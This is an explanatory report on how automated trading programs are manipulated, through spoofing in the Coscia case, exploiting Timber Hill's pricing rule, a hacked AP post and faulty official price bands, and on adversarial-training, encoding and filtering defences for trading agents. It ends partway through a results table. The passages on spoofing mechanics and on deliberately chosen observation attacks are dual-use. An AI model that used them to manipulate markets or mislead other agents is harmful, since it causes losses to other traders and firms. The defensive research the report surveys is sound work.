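Michael Coscia traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. In 2011, he used a program that placed a small order he wanted filled and large orders he meant to cancel on the other side of the order book. The large orders made the book look lopsided, which moved the price towards his small order. Once that order filled, the program cancelled the large ones and repeated the process in the opposite direction, so he bought low and sold high.

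A full cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times between August and October 2011 and made about 1.4 million dollars. No person could have read the order book and traded that quickly, so most of the orders placed in response must have come from other programs. It is unknown whether those programs followed fixed rules or used learned models.

A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the trial judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017), he was the first trader convicted under the US anti-spoofing provision, and no federal appeals court had previously given guidance on its scope.

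The case confirms that spoofing can work in real markets as it did in Wang and colleagues' simulation, and that small gains add up when a program repeats it thousands of times.

### How the law treats intent

Under the American provision, whether an order is spoofing depends on what the trader intended when placing it. A trader who orders 500 shares intending to buy them, then cancels when bad news arrives, has not spoofed.

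An ordinary trading program's code can be evidence of intent to spoof because it sets out when to cancel orders, but a trained policy contains no such instruction. Cartea and colleagues found that spoofing can be part of a market maker's most profitable strategy, so an agent trained only for profit may learn to spoof without its owner intending it. The network's weights would not show whether the owner did.

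By contrast, the Norwegian law in the Timber Hill case implements a European Union directive that defines manipulation mainly by its effect. The definition covers orders and trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an artificial level. Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett) explains that lawmakers expected intent to be hard to prove, so someone can manipulate a market without meaning to.

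The Norwegian judges cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that an artificial price does not have to last for any minimum time. In that case, a trader pushed a share's price down to 73 euros for one second and bought 4,350 shares during that second. The price soon settled at 80.15 euros, a gain of almost 10 percent, or about 31,000 euros.

Read literally, these rules would also cover ordinary trading. A large buyer who splits an order into small pieces, as an execution agent does, hides the real demand and so gives the market a misleading signal. The Norwegian court said that lawmakers clearly had not meant to ban such trading, and that judges must therefore apply an unwritten exception for conduct like this.

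The Timber Hill case depended on this exception. A trial court convicted both traders in October 2010, gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days, and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. In May 2012, all five Supreme Court judges agreed that the trades met the definition of manipulation. Unlike ordinary speculators, who try to profit from price movements, the two traders had created the movements themselves. The judges nevertheless upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

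The majority gave several reasons, and Judge Webster, who wrote for it, admitted to some doubt:

- The traders acted openly and gave no false information.
- They were small, and their trades had little potential to harm the wider market.
- Expert witnesses and other market participants regarded the method as generally accepted.
- The trades helped to remove an inefficiency, because Timber Hill eventually changed its program.
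- A firm may reasonably choose a cheap, imperfect program and accept that others will sometimes profit from it.

The last reason matters most for trading agents because it implies that some losses to clever opponents are an operating cost. Under that reasoning, criminal law would give the owner of an exploitable policy little protection, and the owner would have to find the flaw.

The minority replied that the traders' only purpose was to profit from prices they had made artificial, and that they could have reported the flaw to the financial supervisor instead of exploiting it for months. The minority also doubted that Timber Hill was the only party affected. The head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and swings in one of the shares had moved the prices of the bank's own products.

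Coscia's large orders and the Norwegians' small purchases both made a program misprice something. But Coscia didn't want his large orders to trade, while the Norwegians bought real shares at prices the program had offered and carried the risk of holding them. Their small purchases also left most of the program's order in place, and the expert witnesses thought a careful observer could tell from this that the higher price was not genuine. An observer has no similar evidence that a large order is false. However, the two courts applied different laws, so neither result shows how the other court would have ruled.

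The Norwegian acquittal is also a weak precedent. In his slides *Robotsaken* ("The robot case"), Knudsen (2012), who had prosecuted the case, asked whether traders were now free to manipulate a market when the other party was a robot. He pointed to the majority's doubt, the need to judge each case on its facts and a new EU regulation, which expressly covers orders placed by algorithms. A passage quoted by Finanstilsynet, the Norwegian financial supervisor, includes orders with a manipulative effect that make it harder for others to identify genuine orders.

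### A false post that moved the whole market

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The post went up at 1:07 p.m., according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The agency's staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes, by which time users had shared the post about 4,000 times.

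The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by up to 0.98 percent. Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* cites Reuters data showing that a three-minute fall briefly removed 136.5 billion dollars from the value of the S&P 500, a broader index. That figure is the change in value of all the shares, most of which nobody sold. A trader who sold at the bottom and bought back after the recovery would have lost about 1 percent of the position.

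It is unclear how much of the selling came from programs. Some programs may have read the post, while others may have sold only because the price was falling, as momentum traders do in a simulator. People may also have sold, since three minutes is long enough to read a short post and place an order. Prices alone do not distinguish these groups. The event shows that one false post from a trusted account can move the whole market, but it does not show that a language-reading agent traded on it.

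The episode also shows how little time an agent has to check a story. Waiting ten minutes for confirmation would have avoided this loss, but the agent would have acted ten minutes late if the report had been true. Comparing sources causes less delay when several independent reports normally appear within seconds.

In 2016, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia announced charges against three alleged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, for computer crimes and the hoax. A grand jury later indicted two of them for conspiracy and identity theft. The Washington Times (2018) reported that both were still at large and that the third had pleaded guilty to related crimes in 2016. The charges did not depend on who had traded on the post or whether the hackers had made money from it.

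### When the official feed was wrong

American exchanges limit how far a share price can move in a short time. A central system calculates a band around a recent average price, and trading pauses if the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there. On 3 June 2024, this system published faulty bands. Its operator, the Consolidated Tape Association, said that the problem lasted from 9:30 to 10:27 a.m. and might have come from a new software release (The Stack, 2024). It switched to a second data centre that was still running the old version.

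The faulty bands triggered trading halts in up to 40 shares and other securities, according to a New York Stock Exchange statement in Fox Business' *NYSE technical trading glitch hits Berkshire Hathaway, others* (2024). The most extreme case was Berkshire Hathaway's class A share, the most expensive on the market. Galik (2024), in *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*, traces its price through the day:

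| Time or event | Price per share |
|---|---|
| Just before the fault | About $622,000 |
| About 9:50 a.m. | About $185 |
| Trading resumes at 11:35:54 | $648,000 |
| Peak, 98 seconds later | $741,971 |
| Close | $631,110 |

Galik is the chief executive of Interactive Brokers, which lost money that day, so his letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission is one party's account. He writes that the public record of trades still showed a last price of about 185 dollars during the halt. Many private investors placed market orders to buy, apparently expecting to pay that price, but when trading resumed, those orders filled at whatever price sellers asked. A limit order at 200 dollars would have gone unfilled.

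These buyers were people, and nothing in Galik's account suggests that a learned model made the same mistake. But an agent that estimated the cost of a purchase from the last price could easily have made it too. Checking a second data vendor might not have helped, because vendors using the same official feed would all have shown 185 dollars.

The band that should have limited the later rise also adjusted to the wrong prices, because it was based on a short running average, which follows errors as quickly as real changes. For this share, the limit was 10 percent above the average trade price over the last five minutes, or over a shorter period just after a reopening. If the average started at $648,000, the limit was $712,800. Trades at $741,971 became possible once the average had risen to about $674,500.

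The exchange cancelled trades at or below 603,718.30 dollars, as Fortune (2024) reported, so nobody kept a share bought for 185 dollars, but it let the high-priced purchases stand because they were inside the published band. Galik argues that without the band system, exchanges could have reviewed any trade more than 3 percent from the reference price, and the reopening price was already 4.2 percent above the price before the fault.

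Interactive Brokers' *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024) reports that the broker lost about 48 million dollars after taking over many of its customers' trades. That is equivalent to the loss on about 430 shares bought at the peak and valued at the day's closing price. The exchange denied the broker's compensation claims in full, though Galik later wrote that the exchange and its affiliate had compensated some other firms.

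Cancelled trades can also distort an agent's training long after the event. If the training data still contained the trades at 185 dollars, an agent that spent all its money at that price and held the shares until the close would appear to multiply its money by about 3,400. Under Huang's logarithmic reward, that purchase would produce a reward of 8.1, more than 8,000 times the 0.00099 in the earlier currency example. The agent could learn to buy after every apparent collapse, even though the trades that produced this profit were cancelled.

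### Which losses become public

Only some losses leave a public record. The Timber Hill trades attracted attention because they set off automatic alarms at the exchange and were easy to see in such thinly traded shares. Kjøde (2010), in *Robotsaken*, notes that only three exchange members were involved and that, in most instances, they accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the volume. Similar trades would have been much harder to pick out in a heavily traded share.

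Trading firms also keep their models secret. Outsiders know how Timber Hill's program set its prices because two traders worked out the rule and a court later described it. A firm whose learned policy loses money to a manipulator has little reason to disclose the weakness. It may also mistake the manipulation for bad luck if it loses only a few thousand kroner in each of several dozen trades.

These cases therefore can't show how many firms use reinforcement learning, or whether learned policies are easier to exploit than fixed rules. They also can't show how often manipulation succeeds, because that would require counting failed attempts, and nobody has a reason to investigate when a program ignores a false order.

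## Tests of agents trained against a hostile market

The traders in Oslo exploited Timber Hill's program for months before the firm changed it. Developers use adversarial training to try to find such weaknesses before an agent trades with real money. They train the agent in a simulated market while an opponent changes that market to make the agent lose.

In most of this work, the opponent changes how the market behaves, but the agent still sees correct data. Good results therefore show that an agent can cope with such changes, but not that it can resist a false price feed.

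### The rules of the game

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, built a game between a market maker and an opponent that controls the market. The market maker trades one asset, whose price follows this rule:

next price = price + bΔt + σW

Here b is the drift, σ is the volatility (fixed at 2), and W is a random number with mean 0 and variance Δt. The price starts at 100. A full episode has 200 steps of Δt = 0.005, so it lasts one unit of time.

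At each step, the market maker chooses how far below the price to bid and how far above it to ask. A quote at distance δ from the price fills at this rate:

fill rate = A × e^(−kδ)

A measures how often orders arrive, and k measures how quickly fills become rarer as the quote moves away from the price. If A is 140, k is 1.5 and both quotes are 0.70 from the price, each quote fills about 49 times per episode and the market maker earns about 69.

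The market maker's reward at each step is:

change in cash and value of holdings − ζH² − (ηH², at the last step only)

H is the number of units held, which is negative for a short position. The terms with ζ and η penalise large holdings. If ζ and η are both zero, the reward depends only on profit. The opponent's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.

Training then proceeds as follows:

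1. The episode starts at a random time, and the market maker starts with between −50 and 50 units.
2. Both sides see the time and the market maker's holdings. The market maker sets its quotes, while the opponent sets b between −5 and 5, A between 105 and 175, and k between 1.125 and 1.875.
3. The simulator draws the price change and the fills, and each side receives its reward.
4. Every 100 steps, both sides adjust their policies with the same actor-critic method.

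Spooner and Savani trained the trading agent and its adversary in parallel over a million episodes. They then froze each in turn and retrained the other. Neither changed its policy, which suggests that the two had reached an approximate equilibrium.

### Where the caution about inventory comes from

For comparison, other market makers were trained in a fixed market (b = 0, A = 140, k = 1.5) or in markets with random settings that stayed the same throughout each episode. The table gives results for 100,000 test episodes in the fixed market. The Sharpe ratios use final profit instead of returns.

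| Training market | Inventory penalty | Average profit | Standard deviation of profit | Sharpe ratio | Standard deviation of final holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 | 7.55 |
| Fixed | ζ = 0.001 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 8.94 | 2.97 |
| Fixed | ζ = 0.01 | 63.4 | 6.8 | 9.36 | 1.45 |
| Random | None | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 | 7.14 |
| Random | ζ = 0.01 | 64.0 | 6.7 | 9.54 | 1.31 |
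| Opponent sets drift | None | 65.5 | 6.9 | 9.51 | 2.14 |
| Opponent sets everything | None | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.94 |

The market maker trained against the full opponent ended with much smaller holdings than the one trained in the fixed market, although neither agent's reward penalised holdings. Its profit was also much steadier.

The opponent's policy explains this. It learned to push the price down as hard as it could when the market maker held stock, and up when the market maker was short. A drift of 5 moves the price by 0.025 per step, so the market maker loses an average of 0.025 × |H| per step on holdings of H. This loss works like an inventory penalty. The explicit penalty with ζ = 0.01 is 0.01 × H², which is larger once |H| exceeds 2.5 units.

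Spooner and Savani also solve a one-step version of the game exactly. For given values of A and k, the best quotes are:

bid distance = 1/k − b, and ask distance = 1/k + b

The paper prints b with the opposite signs, which contradicts its own profit formula. If k is 1.5 and the opponent lowers the price by 0.025, the market maker should bid 0.69 below the price and ask 0.64 above it. It then buys less often and sells more often, which reduces its holdings.

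Adversarial training raised the Sharpe ratio by 76 percent over the unpenalised agent trained in the fixed market, but by only 4 percent over the best penalised agent trained there. A well-chosen penalty therefore gives much of the same benefit. With adversarial training, the developer does not have to choose that penalty but must still set the opponent's limits.

The benefit of training against an opponent also depends on what the opponent controls. When it could set only A or only k, training against it brought no improvement. The opponent made fills as rare as possible, which hurts any market maker and offers little to learn from.

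When agents trained in the fixed market traded in random markets, their average profit stayed the same but its variance rose by 98 percent. The variance rose by 86 percent for agents trained in random markets, so random variation in training helped only a little. Spooner and Savani write that the adversarially trained agent also did best in random and hostile markets, but they give no figures for those tests.

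### A hostile market is different from a false feed

The related paper *Robust Trading via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* presents this kind of training as protection against price manipulation. That is reasonable for a manipulator who actually moves the price, although the simulated opponent unrealistically has access to the market maker's exact holdings and can move the price for free.

Spooner and Savani's tests do not measure protection against false data, because the opponent can move the price but cannot misreport it. The market maker observes only the time and its own holdings, and the simulator always measures its quotes from the true price.

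Suppose the true price is 100.00 but a faulty feed shows 100.70. A market maker that quotes 0.70 either side of the displayed price bids 100.00 and asks 101.40. Under the fill formula with the usual settings, its bid fills about eight times as often as its ask. The market maker earns no spread on its purchases because it buys at the true price, and it would overpay if the error were any larger.

A market maker that is cautious about inventory would limit the damage by lowering both quotes as its holdings grew. But it would lower them only after making the bad purchases, and nothing in its training would help it recognise the false price.

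Zhang and colleagues' robot scored well when its observations contained random errors but failed when the errors were deliberately chosen, so even training on one kind of observation error may not protect an agent against another. Training in a hostile market with error-free observations gives even less reason to expect protection against observation errors.

Spoofing falls between these cases. It changes the real order book, so a simulated opponent could in principle reproduce it by placing false orders, and the agent could learn that order-book imbalance has become a poor signal. Spooner and Savani's opponent cannot do this because their model has no order book.

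Bai and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Gašperov and Kostanjčar in which the opponent interferes with the agent's actions by displacing its market-making quotes. This prepares the agent for orders that go out at the wrong price, which is a different problem from false data.

### Letting the market maker stop quoting

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, repeated the experiment with new code, a different actor-critic method and the same limits on the opponent. They also found that adversarial training improved the Sharpe ratio. Unlike the results of the attacks on recorded data, this result has been independently replicated at least once, though in the same model of the market.

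In one test, researchers trained the opponent first, stored its policy in the simulator, and then trained the market maker against it. This is simpler than training both together, but the market maker may learn to beat that opponent and remain weak against others.

They then let one version of the market maker quote on both sides or not at all, and let another also quote on one side only. The second version could stop bidding while the price fell if it held too much stock. Declining to quote at times improved returns, Sharpe ratios or both.

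Exchanges limit this freedom. The paper cites a London Stock Exchange rule that requires registered market makers to quote for at least 90 percent of the mandatory period, and a Deutsche Börse rule that requires 50 percent on a monthly average. The trained agents could mostly meet such rules, and some quoted 99.9 percent of the time.

The option to stop could also help when data are wrong, but only if the agent can tell that something is wrong. These agents based their decisions on the time and their holdings, as Spooner and Savani's did.

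### Preparing for the agent's own market impact

An agent trained only on recorded prices can't learn how its own orders move the market. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (Ma and Huang, 2025) addresses this with a robust decision process, in which the agent is trained for the worst market in an uncertainty set.

Most such sets are symmetric, so if they allow the price to rise by some amount after an order, they also allow it to fall by that amount. But the direction of market impact depends on the order, since a purchase tends to raise the price and a sale tends to lower it.

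The extra possibilities matter only when one of them is the worst case. An agent that has just bought 100 shares would lose most if the price then fell, and a symmetric set includes the possibility that the agent's own purchase causes that fall. The agent may then hold fewer shares than it should, to guard against a fall that its order is unlikely to cause.

Ma and Huang replace the symmetric set with an elliptic one. For each state s and action a, it contains these changes u to the probabilities of the possible next states:

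U(s, a) = {u : ‖u − u₁‖ + ‖u − u₂‖ + … + ‖u − u_N‖ ≤ β, and the entries of u add up to 0}

The points u₁ to u_N are the foci, β sets the size, and ‖·‖ measures distance. With two foci and ordinary straight-line distance, this is the definition of an ellipse. With a single focus at zero, it gives the usual symmetric set.

For example, a purchase might fill one cent above the expected price, at that price, or one cent below it, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent. One focus is at no change in these probabilities, and the other is at (+0.10, 0, −0.10), which makes the expensive fill more likely. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences, and β is 0.24. The change (+0.10, 0, −0.10) belongs to the set because its distances to the two foci add up to 0.20, while the opposite change is excluded because its distances add up to 0.60. A symmetric set of radius 0.20 around zero would contain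 both changes.

Ma and Huang derive a formula for the worst u for some choices of distance and foci. Training then requires only one extra term in each value update, the discounted sum over next states of the change in each state's probability times that state's value.

The agents trained on minute-by-minute prices from May 2021 to May 2022 without market impact, and were then tested from June to December 2022 with simulated impact. The simulator fills a large order at successively worse prices in a reconstructed order book. In one example, 100 Amazon shares cost 223.95 dollars each, while 1,000 shares cost an average of 224.21 dollars each. Each account started with about 100,000 dollars. SPY is a fund that follows the S&P 500.

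| Asset | Method | Final value | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Momentum rule | $96,334 | −0.95 | 4.2% |
| Meta | Ordinary agent | $120,347 | 1.74 | 11.3% |
| Meta | Symmetric set | $97,103 | −0.28 | 13.4% |
| Meta | Elliptic set | $138,011 | 2.48 | 9.9% |
| Microsoft | Momentum rule | $105,163 | 1.10 | 5.3% |
| Microsoft | Ordinary agent | $87,440 | −1.75 | 16.9% |
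| Microsoft | Symmetric set | $92,159 | −0.82 | 11.2% |
| Microsoft | Elliptic set | $111,485 | 1.20 | 10.1% |
| SPY | Momentum rule | $107,333 | 1.69 | 3.2% |
| SPY | Ordinary agent | $91,947 | −1.64 | 11.9% |
| SPY | Symmetric set | $100,560 | 0.17 | 6.4% |
| SPY | Elliptic set | $109,272 | 1.60 | 5.8% |

The agent with the elliptic set finished with the most money every time. Ma and Huang also claim that it always had the highest Sharpe ratio, but on SPY the momentum rule scored higher. That rule had the smallest drawdown on all three assets.

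The reported settings cast doubt on the cause of these gains. The size β is 0.0001 for both kinds of set, so the symmetric set can move at most 0.005 percentage points of probability between fill prices, which should hardly affect training. Yet on Meta, the agent trained with this set lost money while the ordinary agent gained 20 percent. If the settings are correct, the gap may reflect chance differences between training runs, and the table has no error bars to rule this out.

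The elliptic settings are also inconsistent. The changes in the focus given for a purchase add up to −0.9, but the formula requires the changes in the set to add up to zero. With β at 0.0001, no change satisfies both conditions, so the set is empty. The program must either differ from the printed description or use the formula where it does not hold.

In another test, agents spread money over five funds. As the portfolio grew towards 200 million dollars, market impact increasingly changed the final value of the ordinary agent's portfolio, while its effect on the robust agent's stayed small. Ma and Huang acknowledge that their simulator leaves out how other traders might react to orders of this size, which could increase the impact.

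### An opponent that changes the economy

In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the opponent controls economic conditions such as interest rates and inflation but cannot set prices directly. A neural network generates prices from the altered conditions and earlier market data.

This generator is a generative adversarial network. One part produces artificial data, another classifies data as real or artificial, and each improves by training against the other. The training is meant to make the artificial data preserve how prices move over time, how assets move together, and how both relate to the economy.

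The trading agent can hold a long position, a short position or nothing in a fund that follows a commodity, a currency pair or a share index. It sees technical indicators, market data and its own last action. It does not see the opponent's changes, which enter as:

true conditions = published conditions + ε × opponent's change

The number ε limits the opponent's power. The formula reflects the real difficulty that official economic figures appear less often than the agent trades and may be out of date.

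The agent cannot observe the true conditions, so it keeps a belief about them and updates it from market data, much like the agents that estimated a hidden market regime.

The opponent is learning too, so the same price fall can mean something different later in training. If each side always responded to the other's latest policy, both could keep cycling through policies without settling. Xia and colleagues therefore train each side against an average of the other's past policies, a method called fictitious self-play. They aim for an equilibrium in which the agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs and the opponent's changes are the most harmful ones available.

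The paper reports higher profit and lower risk than nine other methods on nine funds, and better results during the COVID-19 pandemic. This supports training for unfamiliar economic conditions. The paper comes closer to the problem of misleading data than the market-making game does, because the published economic conditions may be wrong. However, the agent still trades at the prices it sees. An intruder who altered those prices could also corrupt the agent's belief about the economy.

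### Stress tests in liquid and illiquid markets

*Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results on when robustness helps. The paper's market maker chooses its quotes and the share of incoming orders to accept. It observes its holdings and recent prices, trades, spreads and volatility.

The uncertainty set contains market movements close to those predicted by a model trained on data. One setting controls how far the probabilities may depart from the prediction. Another controls how widely the worst case spreads over alternative movements, and this second setting had a larger effect on the agent's quotes.

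The researchers calibrated the simulator to real trading data and divided each day into 390 one-minute steps. They trained all agents in its calm version, then tested them under five kinds of stress. The robust agent in this table uses the settings that had the best Sharpe ratio on separate validation data.

| Simulated market | Ordinary agent's profit | Robust agent's profit | Ordinary agent's Sharpe ratio | Robust agent's Sharpe ratio |
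|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1,885 | 1,845 | 38.19 | 47.03 |
| Price stress | 1,899 | 1,847 | 12.17 | 14.82 |
| Liquidity dries up | 989 | 984 | 31.47 | 41.62 |
| Excess of buy orders | 2,644 | 2,649 | 16.92 | 28.37 |
| Excess of sell orders | 2,587 | 2,575 | 12.88 | 23.43 |
| Fewer fills | 429 | 384 | 27.41 | 34.72 |

Under price stress, profit fell slightly, but steadier results raised the Sharpe ratio by 21.8 percent. Steadier results also accounted for the gain in most of the other tests. The gain also depended on how the researchers chose the settings. A robust agent chosen for its validation profit had lower Sharpe ratios than the ordinary agent under price stress (11.51) and when liquidity dried up (29.54).

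A ratio of 38 means that average profit was 38 times its standard deviation, so a losing day would almost never occur. Real market making is riskier than that. One likely reason for the difference is that the model leaves out adverse selection, in which a market maker loses money to better-informed traders who buy just before the price rises or sell just before it falls. A manipulator who knows what will happen next causes the same kind of loss.

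Chen, Nguyen and colleagues also tested the agents on recorded data from 2019 and 2020 for two heavily traded US stocks, Apple and Tesla, and two less liquid ones, McCormick and Twilio. Each cell gives the profit, with the Sharpe ratio in parentheses.

| Stock and year | Ordinary agent | Robust agent chosen by profit | Robust agent chosen by Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2019 | 197 (0.58) | 221 (1.52) | 175 (1.40) |
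| Tesla, 2019 | 3,298 (1.56) | 3,239 (1.39) | 693 (4.74) |
| McCormick, 2019 | −94 (−0.66) | −29 (−0.64) | −29 (−0.64) |
| Twilio, 2019 | −10 (−0.03) | 73 (0.32) | 54 (0.50) |
| Apple, 2020 | 419 (1.87) | 468 (4.55) | 207 (5.52) |
| Tesla, 2020 | 1,394 (1.57) | 1,547 (2.41) | 1,067 (3.95) |
| McCormick, 2020 | −669 (−0.73) | −610 (−0.74) | −721 (−0.79) |
| Twilio, 2020 | −74 (−0.08) | 92 (0.43) | −152 (−0.27) |

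In 2020, which included the pandemic crash, robust training helped on both liquid stocks. On the illiquid ones, the more cautious agent lost more than the ordinary agent. The researchers attribute this to the cautious agent trading less often, which gave it fewer chances to earn the spread or sell unwanted stock. Every learned agent lost money on McCormick in both years, so not quoting would have been better.

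Four stocks are too few to separate the effect of liquidity from other differences between the companies. The fills were also simulated, and their probability depended only on how far the agent's quotes were from the price. The traders in the recorded data could not notice the agent's habits and exploit them.

The agent's response to lopsided trading shows why these stress tests reveal little about manipulation. When buy orders outnumbered sell orders, the robust agent placed both its buy and sell quotes closer to the price than the ordinary agent did. The paper interprets this as a sensible use of an informative signal. But someone who created the imbalance with small real trades, as the Oslo traders did, might want that response.

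### What robustness costs in calm markets

In the simulations, training against a hostile market lowered profits slightly and made them less variable, a trade-off many firms would accept. Spooner and Savani's adversarially trained market maker earned 2.8 percent less than the ordinary market maker in the fixed market, and the standard deviation of its profit was 44 percent lower. In the calm version of the 2026 simulator, the robust agent's profit was 2.1 percent lower and the standard deviation was 20.5 percent lower.

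The results were less favorable on recorded data from 2019, a relatively stable year. The robust agent chosen by Sharpe ratio earned 11 percent less than the ordinary agent on Apple and 79 percent less on Tesla, although its Sharpe ratio on Tesla tripled.

A firm could also reduce risk by running the ordinary agent at a smaller size. If profit and risk shrink in proportion, running the ordinary Tesla agent at 21 percent of its size would match the robust agent's profit of 693, with a standard deviation of about 444. The robust agent's standard deviation was about 146, so it reduced risk more than a smaller position would have. But to match the ordinary agent's full-size profit, the firm would have to run the robust agent at nearly five times its size, and there might not be enough trades available in the market.

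The net cost of robustness also depends on how often bad conditions occur. Suppose a robust agent gives up 2 units of profit on each calm day and saves 50 on each crisis day. Robustness then raises average profit only if more than one day in 26 is a crisis. None of these studies estimates that frequency, so they don't show whether the protection is worthwhile for a firm that cares mainly about average profit.

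### How the researchers chose the limits

The meaning of "robust" in each study depends on the limits placed on the opponent, since an opponent with no limits would make every policy lose and the agent would learn nothing from one with very tight limits.

Spooner and Savani let A and k vary by up to 25 percent above or below values from an earlier model. They chose a drift of up to 5 in either direction without fitting it to market data. This drift is mild. With the usual settings and quotes 0.67 from the price, the market maker waits an average of about four steps to sell a unit it has bought. In that time, the worst drift costs it about 0.10, while the two trades earn it 1.33. The drift would have to be about 14 times as large to cancel the gain.

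Ma and Huang tried five sizes between 0.00001 and 0.1 and kept the one that performed best in the training period. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings on validation data, which in the simulation came only from the calm market. Both procedures select settings that work well under familiar conditions, without measuring how far a real market could depart from the training data or how far a manipulator could push it.

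A developer could instead measure market impact from past orders and set the limits to cover, for example, 95 percent of the observed price changes. This would work well for training an agent to handle the price impact of its own trades. It would work less well against manipulators, who may look for conditions just outside the historical record.

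## Tests of methods that check inputs or bound the damage

An agent trained against a hostile market still receives accurate data. To protect an agent from false data, a developer can change how the data are encoded, train the agent to tolerate errors, filter its inputs, or limit what it can do when misled. An attacker who knows about a defence can often work around it, so success against an attacker who doesn't know about it is weak evidence that the defence works.

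### How the order book is encoded

Most models receive the order book as a list of each price and its size, starting with the best price. Suppose the sell side has 300 shares at 100.02, 400 at 100.04 and 250 at 100.05, and someone offers one share at 100.03, where there were no orders.

| Encoding | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three best levels | 300 at 100.02, 400 at 100.04, 250 at 100.05 | 300 at 100.02, 1 at 100.03, 400 at 100.04 |
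| Size at each price from 100.02 to 100.05 | 300, 0, 400, 250 | 300, 1, 400, 250 |
| Running total of those sizes | 300, 300, 700, 950 | 300, 301, 701, 951 |

In the list of levels, the one-share order changes the second size from 400 to 1 and the third from 250 to 400, and the order for 250 shares drops off the list. The sizes change by a total of 549. In the other two encodings, each price keeps its place, so the numbers barely change.

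In *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models*, Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021) compared these three encodings on ten days of data for five Helsinki stocks. They trained price-prediction models on unaltered books, then tested them on books in which minimum-size orders filled the empty price levels on both sides. They added no orders between the best bid and best ask, so the mid price and the correct forecast stayed the same.

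| Model | Levels, unaltered | Levels, altered | Size at each price, with or without added orders | Running total, with or without added orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 53.0% | 49.4% | 59.6% | 54.2% |
| Perceptron | 60.1% | 50.3% | 69.5% | 71.3% |
| LSTM | 70.7% | 57.8% | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| DeepLOB | 77.3% | 51.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Temporal convolutional network | Not tested | Not tested | 77.8% | 78.8% |

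DeepLOB, which combines a convolutional network with an LSTM, was the most accurate model on unaltered levels and lost the most accuracy when the levels were altered. A convolutional network applies the same weights to each group of neighbouring inputs, which makes sense only if the inputs are evenly spaced, and price levels are not. In a companion paper, *How Robust are Limit Order Book Representations under Data Perturbation?* (2021), DeepLOB's accuracy fell to 47.5 percent. The price barely changed in 47 percent of the test cases, so a model could score about that well by always predicting "little change", and DeepLOB made that prediction almost every time.

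The new encodings also improved accuracy on unaltered data, which is unusual for a defence. But the test favoured them, because a one-share order is tiny in any encoding based on size. A spoofer's 600 shares would still appear as 600. The researchers did not test one-share orders inside the spread, which could shift every entry because the new encodings are centred on the mid price. They also did not design an attack against the new encodings or let an agent trade on the forecasts.

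### Training an agent to tolerate errors

Adversarial training can also use false observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Tang and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that starts with an agent that already performs well. At each training step, an attacker calculates a change to the observation that makes a bad action more likely. The agent acts on the false observation, the environment responds from its true state, and the agent learns from the result.

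Like the limits on a hostile market, the size of the change is hard to choose, partly because errors compound over an episode. This may be why the humanoid agent that Zhang and colleagues trained on attacked observations did so badly.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* instead adjusts the attack's strength to the situation. If the agent could earn 100 from a state without an attack and 20 under the worst one, a setting of 0.5 keeps the attack weak enough that the agent can still earn 60. A second network estimates how much reward the agent could still earn at each strength. Agents trained this way coped with a wider range of attack strengths than agents trained at a fixed or randomly chosen strength, and they still did well without an attack.

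None of these methods was tested on trading. The closest example in finance is *AAMDRL* (2020), which adds noise to the observations of an agent that divides money among assets. Its method is called "adversarial policy gradient", but the noise is random, so the agent does not train against an opponent who chooses the worst error. Nehemya and colleagues did retrain price predictors on deliberately altered data, but this made the predictors much less accurate on ordinary data.

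Smoothing the policy is an alternative to training on attacks. Zhang and colleagues' penalty for acting differently in neighbouring states has the general form:

training loss = ordinary loss + κ × largest difference between the agent's response to s and to any permitted ŝ

The constant κ sets how much the developer is willing to give up for stability. For a Q-learning agent, the penalty applies when a permitted change to the input could raise another action's estimated value above that of the preferred one. Zhang and colleagues then attacked the trained agents with full knowledge of their networks, though only on games and simulated robots.

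Smoothing a policy might hurt performance more in trading. In the earlier example of buying on a signal, the gradual policy earned less than the abrupt one and lost a larger share of its profit to the attack. A smooth policy misses good trades whenever the best action changes abruptly at a threshold.

### Filtering and combining inputs

A filter tries to repair each observation before the agent acts, without changing the policy. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) tested three filters on a simulated car. The first added random noise to break up the attacker's pattern, the second was an autoencoder, and the third used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the main patterns of variation in the data. They also tested the average of the three filtered observations. The attacker used FGSM,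 and each result covers 100 episodes.

| What the agent received | Reward, highway | Collision rate, highway | Reward, merging | Collision rate, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| Attacked data | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
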